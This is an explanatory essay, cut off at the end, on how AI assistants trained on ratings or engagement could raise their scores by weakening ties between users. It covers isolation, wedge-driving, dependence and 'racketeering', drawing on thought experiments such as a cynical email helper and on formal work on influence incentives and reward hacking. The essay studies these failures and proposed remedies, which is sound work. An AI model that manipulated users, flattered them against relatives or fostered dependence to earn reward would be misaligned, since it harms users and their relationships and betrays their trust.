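# Assistants that satisfy users by reshaping the relationships between them

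## How changing a relationship can count as satisfying people

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced AI assistants as artificial agents that take instructions in natural language, then plan and carry out a series of actions in line with the user's expectations. Developers train many of these systems on signs of user satisfaction, such as ratings. An assistant that serves people who know one another can earn better ratings by meeting more of their wishes. It can also earn them by changing how those people relate to each other so that fewer of their wishes conflict, and ratings alone do not distinguish the two methods.

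A *principal*, a term from economics, is a person on whose behalf an AI system should act, as a client is a lawyer's principal. A *shared assistant* is one AI system that acts for two or more principals. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that developers designed around one user but that now involve other people. Some of those people never use the assistant and only appear in someone else's messages or within range of a microphone.

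A *demand conflict* occurs when meeting one user's wish makes it harder to meet another's. Chen and colleagues give the example of household members who ask the same smart-home assistant for different temperatures. In the design workshops behind *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a study of shared home assistants, one participant wanted to lock some settings so that a sister could not change them. A *tie* is a relationship between two people, which can grow stronger or weaker. Close ties tend to produce demand conflicts because people who share a house, a car or a weekend have more wishes that affect one another.

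### Three ways to remove a conflict from the score

Suppose two flatmates share an assistant. One wants friends over on Friday and the other wants a quiet evening.

The assistant might find a compromise, such as having the friends leave at ten. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compare this task to that of a chief executive whose directors disagree about priorities. The chief executive looks for a plan that partly addresses each director's concerns, and the directors don't have to change their minds. Critch and Krueger also warn that techniques for finding such plans could be used to manipulate people. In the flat, an assistant that knows which flatmate cares less, and what would make her give way, has the information it needs either to find a compromise or to manipulate her.

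The assistant might also change what someone wants, for example by persuading the quiet flatmate that she does not mind the noise. This can be harmless, since she may discover that she likes the friends. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) separates preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI system nudging people towards preferences that are easier to fulfil as a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well through a strategy that defeats the purpose of the score. Its standard example of reward hacking is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean.

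The remaining possibility is to change the relationship. The flatmates stop eating together, stop asking each other about plans, and eventually one of them moves out. She still likes quiet Fridays and he still likes company, but their wishes no longer conflict. In practice, changing wants and changing relationships are hard to separate, because people who have fallen out also stop wanting things from each other. A lock on the thermostat settings is a compromise, because it keeps two wishes from conflicting without changing the relationship.

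The standard mathematics of shared assistants does not account for this possibility. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant's task as choosing an action *a* that maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …, within rules about authority and privacy. Here U₁ measures how well the action serves the first user, and w₁ is how much that user counts. The paper's tests fix the utilities beforehand, so the assistant can raise the sum only by better serving the wants people already have. Outside a test, what users want depends partly on what the assistant has already done.

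### Isolation, wedge-driving and dependence

Ties can change in several ways that lower the number of conflicts.

*Isolation* is the weakening of a person's ties to others in general. Every Thursday a man asks his assistant whether he should go to choir practice when he is tired, and it says he has earned a night in. It gives similar answers about football and about lunch with his cousins. Each answer pleases him, and after a year hardly anyone invites him out in the evening.

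*Wedge-driving* is an increase in distrust or hostility between particular people or groups. For example, a woman asks an assistant to help her reply to her mother about Christmas, and the assistant remarks that her mother seems to be trying to control her. If it makes such remarks often enough, she may stop making plans with her mother, while her other relationships stay the same.

*Dependence* is reliance on a system for things that a person got, or could get, from other people. For example, a teenager who used to take homework and worries to an older brother now takes them to a chatbot, even if the siblings never quarrelled. The term is neutral, and dependence can be harmless. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a study of companion chatbots, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They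 don't set the threshold by intensity alone, because someone would then have to decide how much emotional support from a machine is too much.

### Two siblings and twenty requests

In an invented example, siblings Ana and Ben together send a shared assistant 20 requests a week. Twelve are separate, such as Ana's dentist appointment or Ben's tax form, and the assistant meets all of them. Eight involve both siblings, such as who gets the car, when to visit their father, and what to cook on Sunday. A compromise satisfies four of these eight, so the weekly score is 16 out of 20.

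Suppose the siblings drift apart. They still send 20 requests a week, but now only two are joint. The assistant meets all 18 separate requests and one of the joint ones, so the score rises to 19.

| Situation | Separate requests met | Joint requests met | Weekly score | Original 20 wishes met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close siblings | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Siblings who have drifted apart | 18 of 18 | 1 of 2 | 19 | 13 |
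| Close siblings, better compromises | 12 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 19 | 19 |

The assistant satisfies half of the joint requests both before and after the siblings drift apart, so it has not become any better at settling disputes. The entire gain comes from fewer requests being joint. If the assistant satisfies every separate request and half of the *j* joint ones, the score is 20 − *j*/2, so every two joint requests that become separate add a point. To gain the same three points while the siblings stay close, it would have to satisfy seven of the eight joint requests, which is much harder.

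The last column measures each situation against what Ana and Ben wanted at the start. After the drift, the assistant still meets their twelve original separate wishes and one of the joint ones, 13 in total. Six easier requests have replaced six of the joint wishes. Ana used to ask for a Sunday dinner that Ben would come to, and she now asks for a recipe for one. The score has risen from 80 to 95 per cent, while the share of the original wishes it meets has fallen from 80 to 65 per cent.

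### Why nobody has to intend it

How could an assistant come to push the siblings in this direction? The answer depends on how developers train such systems.

A *reward* is a number that measures how well the system did. In the example, it is one point for each satisfied request. A *policy* is the system's learned rule for what to do in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that earned high reward become more frequent. In *training on user feedback*, the reward comes from people rating a conversation or picking the better of two answers. As Yang and colleagues point out, the usual method reduces these preferences to a single number, which doesn't distinguish Ana's approval of a fair arrangement with Ben from her approval of a recipe for one person.

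This kind of feedback also arrives early. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers rely on reactions to single conversations, whereas effects on relationships build up over months. A rating given right after a conversation cannot reflect a distance that develops between siblings months later.

It cannot reward that coolness either. Whether pushing Ana and Ben apart increases the total reward depends on the *planning horizon*, the stretch of future time over which training adds up the reward. Suppose the push causes four weeks of quarrels, during which the weekly score falls from 16 to 15, and the score then settles at 19. Over five weeks, the total is 79 points, against 80 for leaving the siblings alone. Over six weeks, it is 98 against 96. A system trained to maximise five weeks of reward would therefore score higher by leaving the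 relationship alone, while one trained on six weeks or more would score higher by damaging it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that long horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate people, since some changes in a person take many steps.

A short horizon is only a partial safeguard, however, because it weakens the pull of later gains but does nothing about answers that please users immediately. If Ana gives a higher rating whenever the assistant tells her that Ben is in the wrong, training will favour such answers even if only that day's rating counts. The flattery then damages her relationship with Ben as a side effect, even if their separation brings no later gain. The two mechanisms would probably need different remedies.

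An *influence incentive* exists when a system would score higher if it changed people. In the siblings' case, it comes from the fact that 19 is more than 16. The incentive is a property of the objective, so it exists even if the developer never notices it and the assistant never learns to exploit it. (*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) offers one of the formal definitions, which come later.) Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because its learning process settles on some other adequate strategy. They say a system has "intent" only if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves its objective. An assistant could therefore damage Ana and Ben's relationship out of trained habit, without planning to and without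 its developer wanting it to. Kirk and colleagues suspect that such cases may be the most worrying, because people have much less practice looking for side effects than for scammers.

### What a full demonstration would have to show

Claims about AI and relationships often rest on one piece of evidence where several are necessary. To establish that an AI system raises its score by reshaping ties, researchers would have to show four things:

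1. The objective rewards the change. The system scores higher when the tie weakens, as it does when Ana and Ben drift apart.
2. The system acts on it. Its advice, its scheduling or its choice of what to pass on does in fact push people apart.
3. Ties change. Ana and Ben see less of each other, trust each other less, or turn to the assistant for what they used to give each other.
4. The reward is the reason. The system behaves this way because training rewarded the consequences, and would behave otherwise if they had earned nothing.

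Each of these can hold without the others. If Ben takes a job in another city, the tie weakens and the score rises, although the assistant did nothing. The assistant might also give divisive advice that Ana ignores. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between behaviour and harm in 114 conversations donated by users of two companion apps. Behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, and visible harm that the coders could link to the chatbot appeared in 10.5 per cent. If a user merely told the chatbot about troubles that had begun elsewhere, the coders did not count them as harm from AI. That rule is sensible, but the transcripts won't show that a friendship faded if the user never mentioned it.

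The hardest part is probably showing that the reward causes the behaviour. Language models learn from text written by people, some of it manipulative, so a model may sow distrust because it imitates that text. Denton and colleagues add that long-term outcomes are difficult to trace to particular model behaviours because so much else happens in users' lives. The cleanest approach is to train two copies of a system, let separation increase the reward for only one of them, and compare the results. Carroll and colleagues discuss the related idea of altering how the system's actions affect the world and seeing whether its behaviour adapts.

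### Ties that people want to leave

A weaker tie is not always a loss. Ben may borrow money and never return it, or shout at Ana whenever they meet. If she asks the assistant to help her see less of him and it does, the six joint wishes disappear because she has given them up. A count of 13 out of 20 then penalizes the assistant for doing what she asked.

So the starting point is an imperfect standard. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to measuring any change against a person's initial state, since people change without being manipulated and many changes do them good. One alternative is to estimate how the person would have changed without the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, says the right comparison depends on the setting and might be a human tutor for an educational system. For advice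 about a brother, it might be what a level-headed friend would have said. Limits on speed need particular care when applied to relationships, because someone leaving a violent partner may have to do so in a day. *Constructive Alignment* is concerned with large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system, especially those that leave the person worse off, and a departure the user has chosen need not be one of them.

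It also matters whether what the assistant suggests is true. If Ben has been taking money from their father's account and the assistant points to the withdrawals, Ana rightly distrusts him more. If the assistant caused the same distrust by hinting at a theft that never happened, it would wrong both siblings. Losing one relationship also does not necessarily isolate a person. A woman who leaves a partner who kept her from her friends may get several of those friends back.

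## The email helper and the mediator: thought experiments from 2020 to 2023

Ana and Ben's assistant scored higher once their wishes stopped conflicting. By contrast, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) contains fictional stories about systems that mostly gain when people cause each other trouble, because people in trouble use the systems more. The paper classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is accountable, for example by whether the makers expected a large effect and whether they expected harm.

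### Many people, one system

In 2020, Critch and Krueger used the term "multi/single delegation" for several people handing a task to one AI system. They expected people to share systems this way soon after one person could delegate effectively to a powerful system, because outsiders would want a say in it and its creators might disagree about how to use it.

A system that serves a committee may need to predict how its members deliberate as well as what each member wants. Critch and Krueger sketch a method that assumes the members behave like an existing model of interacting agents, fits that model to the committee's past behaviour, and uses it to predict what they would decide. Such a model could fill in details that a longer meeting would have settled, and predict what would happen if one member considered leaving to build a rival system. Their warning about manipulation applies here too,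 since the same model could probably predict which remark would turn the others against that member.

They also propose that the committee should be able to discuss the system in private, and that the system should ignore those discussions even if they leak. They acknowledge that this conflicts with modelling the committee's deliberations. Another drawback is that members may never notice a leak if the system doesn't act on it.

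### The Cynical Email Helper

In the first story, a company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts full replies to emails. Many users don't understand its suggestions, so the company adds a private note explaining each one. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the helper suggests accepting and asking to arrive at nine. The note explains that the user has plans with Kevin until 8:30 and doesn't need to tell Julia, who might be jealous or offended.

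The helper learns from whether users send its suggestions. Users send more of them when the accompanying note makes them nervous, because the helper then seems to be guiding them through a tricky situation. It therefore learns to recommend secrecy and warn of offence increasingly often. Users become anxious about writing to each other, and as frank messages become rare, people take offence more easily. The warnings may even become more accurate, because Julia has become touchier.

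This is wedge-driving between a user and everyone they write to. As when the assistant flattered Ana about Ben, the reward is immediate and the damage to the friendship is a side effect.

### Racketeering

The Corrupt Mediator is a similar story about governments. Neighbouring states use a company's software to negotiate laws and treaties, and the software learns strategies that increase engagement. It keeps settling short-term disputes, which relieves the staff, but the agreements become more complex. The governments grow dependent on the software to handle foreign affairs. Trade between them declines, and wars become more frequent as the governments have less reason to cooperate.

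In another story, a company called X-corp uses automated A/B testing, which tries different versions of a product and keeps whichever performs better. The tests show that X-corp gains users when its existing users create problems for each other that only its tools can solve. Each new user then creates problems for others, who then need the tools too.

Critch and Russell call this kind of strategy *racketeering*, meaning that the system creates new problems for users that make them rely on it more. In a criminal protection racket, a gang sells protection from its own violence. Training that rewards engagement could produce the same pattern in an AI system. They distinguish racketeering from deception, in which a system earns good feedback by seeming more helpful than it is, whereas a racketeering system may give real help with problems it caused.

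One of their examples is raising other people's expectations of the user. Suppose an assistant writes a man's birthday messages, which are long, witty and always on time, and his friends come to expect them. If he goes back to writing his own, a plain "happy birthday" seems cold, though it would have pleased everyone two years earlier. He can write as well as before, but giving up the assistant would now hurt his standing with his friends.

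Their other example is debilitating the user. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of 302 people writing with a language model, found that trust in the model generally rose as people worked, while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. This may be an early sign of debilitation, but the change was in confidence during one session, and it would take a longer study to show a loss of skill.

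In an assistance game, a system is unsure what its user wants and learns it from the user's behaviour. Critch and Russell think such games would make racketeering a poor strategy, unless the designers specify the game wrongly.

### The Indulging Advice Bot

The remaining story depends less on learning. Developers test a chatbot for people under stress for six months, and its users report a large benefit and almost never regret using it. The developers then release a free version that works offline, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. Someone who is the only one among their friends to hear this may think about quitting a job and then forget about it, but when several friends hear it, they discover that they are all thinking of leaving and quit their jobs or colleges together.

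The feedback comes from a trial that didn't recruit whole groups of friends, so the developers never saw how the advice worked in a group. Users' ties to employers and colleges break, but their friendships may even become closer. The same advice could damage families if the source of stress were a person. Five relatives might each put up with a difficult aunt for the sake of the other four, until the assistant advises all five to see less of her.

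Critch and Russell propose that systems should have *scope sensitivity*, which means acting more cautiously when more copies are running. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a relaxing walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would cause a crush. Each copy would need a rough estimate of how many others exist, which is difficult for a program to get when it runs offline.

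### What each story assumes

| Story | Feedback signal | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Cynical Email Helper | Users send its suggestions | Nervous users send more suggestions than calm ones, and their wariness spreads to the people they write to |
| Corrupt Mediator | Negotiators keep using it | Staff who like quick settlements decide how much governments use it, and nobody traces the growing complexity to the software |
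| X-corp's A/B tests | The number of users grows | The tests pick up trouble that one user causes another, and managers don't act on how the winning versions win |
| Indulging Advice Bot | Trial users are satisfied | Friends receive the same advice and take it more seriously together |

X-corp's story depends on how the company measures success. A simple A/B test shows each version to a random half of the users. If one version makes people troublesome to everyone they know, their friends in both halves will need more help, so comparing the halves may not reveal the effect. The effect would be easier to detect if X-corp tried each version on a whole town, or credited each new user to the person whose behaviour brought them in.

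The email story depends on a guess about how a nervous user would react. The user might send the suggested reply, but might also delete it and phone Julia.

### Would anyone stop it?

Users might notice the pattern and leave, but in the email story this takes years, partly because each note is plausible on its own. Even an explicit warning may not be enough. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with users more than the facts warrant. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy or its impact slightly reduced people's trust and their willingness to return, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited effect on how far the advice swayed them. Such labels would put only a little pressure on a company that depends on repeat use.

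Competition would restrain some of these systems more than others. People can change email helpers even if their friends don't, so a rival that left its users calmer could attract them, unless it also trained on sent messages and drifted the same way. Leaving X-corp is harder, because the trouble comes from other people who still use its tools. Switching wouldn't solve the problem for the man with the witty birthday messages either, because a more honest assistant wouldn't lower his friends' expectations.

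Companies could also ask users how they feel. Critch and Russell's fictional developers wish they had asked people how they were feeling about their email, which would have measured the product's effect separately from its use. The question is easy to ask and would probably have revealed the problem with the email helper early. But the Advice Bot's trial users were happy, so a useful survey would also have to cover groups of friends and the people who receive the messages. Someone would then have to act on the results. At X-corp, worried employees complain, and one brings in outside auditors. The auditors can't make sense of the testing system, which no regulation requires X-corp to make intelligible, and they find no fault.

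### Experiments on suggested replies

Parts of the email story can be compared with experiments on "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue, and the researchers randomly assigned who could use smart replies. When people used more smart replies, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. The partners' own messages also became more positive, even when the researchers excluded smart replies from the analysis.

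But the more people thought their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they considered that partner. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people were judged less cooperative for help they hadn't used. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests this may be because readers think they learn less about the sender's moral character from a message with an AI label.

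The second experiment is closer to the Cynical Email Helper. Hohenstein and colleagues studied conversations between 291 pairs of people and gave some pairs only negative suggestions. Those pairs' conversations became more negative than the ones with positive suggestions or with Google's standard ones. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed the suggested messages from the analysis, so the negative tone came from the suggestions. The email story requires that tone to spread to what people write themselves, which it had not done over about six minutes.

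Suggestions can also improve a conversation when their designers aim for that. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, the language model GPT-3 offered one person more respectful ways to phrase their messages. Users accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversations about 4 percentage points higher and became more willing to respect political opponents, while views on gun laws changed no more than in ordinary chats. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining effect. The high acceptance rate matters for the email story because it shows that a helper can get people to send its suggestions without frightening them. The researchers did not test whether fear would work even better, which is the comparison needed for the email story.

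With later models, suggested wording has had little effect on trust between strangers. Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, had people write a message asking another player to trust them with money. Messages written with AI help were warmer and took less time to write. They earned about as much trust as unaided messages in one experiment and slightly less money in the other. People react more strongly when AI takes over the decision. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that 74 per cent of players trusted a human partner, but 62 per cent did when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for that partner. When players couldn't tell who was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards humans.

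These were brief encounters between strangers, whereas the email helper works on people who know each other. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, came somewhat closer by asking 175 Japanese and American employees to write to an imagined boss they had known for several years. Each wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with a deferential, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted expressions such as apologies and polite requests. Compared with writing alone, Americans used 4.9 more of these expressions per 100 words with the apologetic draft, and Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer with the direct draft.

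About 94 per cent of the words in the Americans' final emails came from the AI, whichever style it offered. A helper that learned only from these emails would have had little way to distinguish which style was the sender's own, or which suited their relationship with the boss. However, Sakai and colleagues had picked drafts that contrasted strongly in style, and this analysis covers only people who asked for both drafts. More than a third of the Americans did not, and one who asked for neither explained, "I don't trust AI in cases that touch on very intricate matters." If many people feel that way, a note that makes a situation seem delicate could lead them to send fewer of the AI's suggestions.

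All of these experiments leave out the email helper's private note, which causes most of the harm in the story. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30 about using AI for advice on their relationships. Most accounts were the opposite of cynical. One woman had lost all her money in a scam and felt that her parents blamed her, until the AI suggested that they were probably worried. She talked to them again, and now tells them more than she used to. A few participants thought that the AI's tendency to avoid conflict might hide deeper problems.

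The interviews also bear on racketeering. People who thought the advice had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time, often because they had learned to manage alone. Those who saw little improvement mostly wanted to keep using it, partly for emotional support. These are a few young people's accounts of themselves, and Wan and Hwang did not interview their partners or parents. But if the pattern is common, a company that trains its assistant to maximise use will tend to reward advice that comforts people without resolving their quarrels.

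## Formal analyses of when a system gains by influencing people

Whether training rewards such advice depends on what the assistant can affect and what counts towards its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check this before training a system, using a diagram of causes and effects.

### Tracing a path from advice to reward

A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes joined by arrows, which run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A decision node represents a choice the system makes, and a utility node represents something that training rewards. State nodes represent the other relevant variables, such as a user's opinions. An arrow from a variable to the decision node means that the system observes that variable before choosing.

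One example from Everitt and colleagues is a recommender system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. Posts also change the user's opinions, which affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling it is a means to more reward, and they prove a test for this. If no path in the diagram runs from the decision through the variable to the reward, there is no such incentive. If a path exists, the diagram "admits" an incentive, meaning one arises for at least some numerical relationships between the variables.

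The formal definition compares two expected rewards. *U* is the total reward when the system behaves optimally, and *X* is the user's opinions. *X(d)* is the opinions that some other posts, *d*, would have produced, and *U[X(d)]* is the total reward if the user held those opinions but still saw the posts the system chose. The incentive exists if *U[X(d)]* and *U* have different expected values under every optimal policy.

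The same test works for a relationship between users. In an invented example, Maya and Tom run a café together and share an assistant. The decision node is the assistant's advice, the state nodes are Maya's wishes, Tom's wishes and the relationship between them, and the utility node is their combined ratings.

| Arrow | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Advice → ratings | People give good answers high ratings |
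| Advice → tie | What the assistant tells Maya about Tom affects how she treats him |
| Tie → each person's wishes | Close partners want more things that involve each other |
| Each person's wishes → ratings | Conflicting wishes are harder to satisfy |

The diagram has a path from advice through the tie and the wishes to the ratings, so it admits an incentive to control the tie. An assistant that never comments on anyone could still have this incentive if it draws up the rota, because the rota determines how often Maya and Tom meet.

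The path does not show whether the assistant would gain by pushing people apart or by bringing them together. The siblings' score generalises to n − (1 − p)j, where *n* is the number of requests, *j* the number of joint ones and *p* the share of joint ones that the assistant satisfies. It rises whenever fewer joint requests go unmet, which can also happen because people make up. Suppose that after a reconciliation Maya and Tom send six joint requests a week instead of four, but accept compromises so readily that only one fails instead of two. The assistant then gains by bringing them together. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which autonomous agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose overall.

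Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot compare the strengths of different incentives and that someone has to know the causal relationships beforehand. The diagrams also struggle with relationships that change over time, which is a serious limitation for studying ties between users. For the recommender, they propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the recommender's reward, provided the model accurately predicts what the original user would have clicked.

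Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat incentives as one of four axes of manipulation, along with intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them, and it helps to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. For harm, they cite a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. They find both covertness and harm difficult to measure. For instance, asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

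When the influence is on a relationship, the answers can differ between the two people in it. Maya may know that she asked the assistant for arguments against Tom, so it has hidden nothing from her. Tom also loses a friend, but he never sees that conversation.

### Incentives that a change in training can expose

A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing who its users are. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news site with inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which can look like an improvement in its recommendations. Similarly, if the assistant at the café sided with Maya so often that Tom stopped using it, his wishes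 would no longer count towards its score.

An incentive of this kind is *hidden* if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it, even with unlimited training. Developers often rely on incentives staying hidden without realising it, for example when they train a system only on immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested how well this keeps the incentive hidden in a small game where a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's score but takes a full point off the next. They trained the program on the current round alone, so it should have defected, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

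They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied more. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, although the reward had not changed. Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes failed even without this selection, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated in the round before.

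A company could make the same mistake with an assistant. It might train each version on ratings of single conversations, then compare twenty versions every few months and keep those that retained the most users. Like the fictional X-corp's tests, this comparison would reward slow changes in people that the training ignores.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which users become more interested in whatever they see and return more often when they like it. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way caused more shift only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, so a weak system could pass a safety check that a stronger version would fail.

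Their proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it isn't there to benefit from changes it has caused. This largely worked in the small games but not in the news simulation. For assistants, it would mean giving each household a different one every few days. The assistants would be much less useful if they couldn't share what they had learned.

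### Predicting a shift before release

Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules for how users' interests change into their simulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to learn such rules from records of what users had seen and chosen. They trained a model on these records to infer each user's preferences and predict how those preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the predictions against the truth, and they were nearly as good as predictions made with full knowledge of the rules.

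In this simulation, some tastes made people's choices less random, so a recommender could get more engagement from people who had them. A recommender trained on long-term engagement drove most users to one such taste. One trained only on immediate engagement did the same, but less strongly.

To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by their "natural" preferences, which they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained a recommender on all three scores, weighted equally, which penalises it for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences.

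| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender had the most engaged users, but they were choosing things their earlier selves would have slightly disliked. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. Training on the learned model instead of the true rules gave similar results. Because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to influence users, their results cannot show how often real recommenders do.

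### When the person who judges also changes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model for training by reward. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function *R*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a set Θ of a person's possible mental states. Each mental state θ includes preferences, beliefs and moods, and has its own reward function R_θ. The rule *T* now gives both the next state of the world and the next mental state, so an action can change what the person wants. The result, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, is called a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*.

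Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates seeing more of them at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, leaving him alone for three steps earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so any system with a horizon of three or more steps gains by converting him.

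A developer who assumes that preferences are fixed writes the reward without θ. The feedback still comes from a person in some mental state, so the training method determines which version of that person judges the system, without anyone having decided it. Recommenders that maximise total clicks use each click as it happens, so Bob judges most of the system's work after it has already changed him. Training on people's comparisons of finished answers, the usual method for language models, is closer to letting the final Bob judge everything, so converting him increases the reward even if the system acts only once.

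Measuring Bob's preferences at the start and training the system on them doesn't solve the problem either. If he already believes in conspiracies, the system will pull him back whenever he begins to doubt them. Such a system may also cause people to lose the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

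As in the siblings' case, a longer planning horizon gives the gains from influence time to outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two mental states, where the person can't return to the first. If the person's average long-run reward is higher after the influence than it could have been otherwise, a system gains by influencing them if its horizon is long enough. But a longer horizon can also include delayed losses. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

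For a shared assistant, the right horizon therefore depends on the kind of damage. A longer horizon might stop the assistant from sharing gossip that pleases Maya today but makes her distrust the assistant next month, while a shorter one might stop it from gradually distancing partners from each other for a gain that comes only next year.

They then compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences a system should serve.

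| Objective | What counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Rewards any influence that wins approval by then |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Can lock people in, or push them away from those preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Preferences people would have had without the system | Rules out helping people improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
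| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The current step alone | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still lead away from it |
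| ParetoUD | Being at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences, with no further improvement possible for one without a loss for another | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Every objective Carroll and colleagues consider either permits unwanted influence in some example or is too cautious to be much use. They assume the developer knows all the preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem.

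The numbers in Bob's case also fit Diana, a tired woman who does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising but is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob, even though the mathematics is the same. The same numbers could also describe an assistant talking a woman out of a good friendship or persuading another to leave a violent partner, if both women are glad afterwards.

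Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to groups by treating the changing preferences as those of a collective. For a relationship, this would hide the problem, because a collective score can rise when people stop wanting things from each other. ParetoUD could instead be applied to Maya's and Tom's separate preferences, both as friends and after a quarrel. But even a reminder of Tom's birthday might then fail the test, because Maya might prefer not to get one if she had quarrelled with him.

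### Removing the reward that runs through a tie

A developer could try to make a system indifferent to its effect on people's preferences, instead of choosing the right preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for variables it calls *delicate*, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

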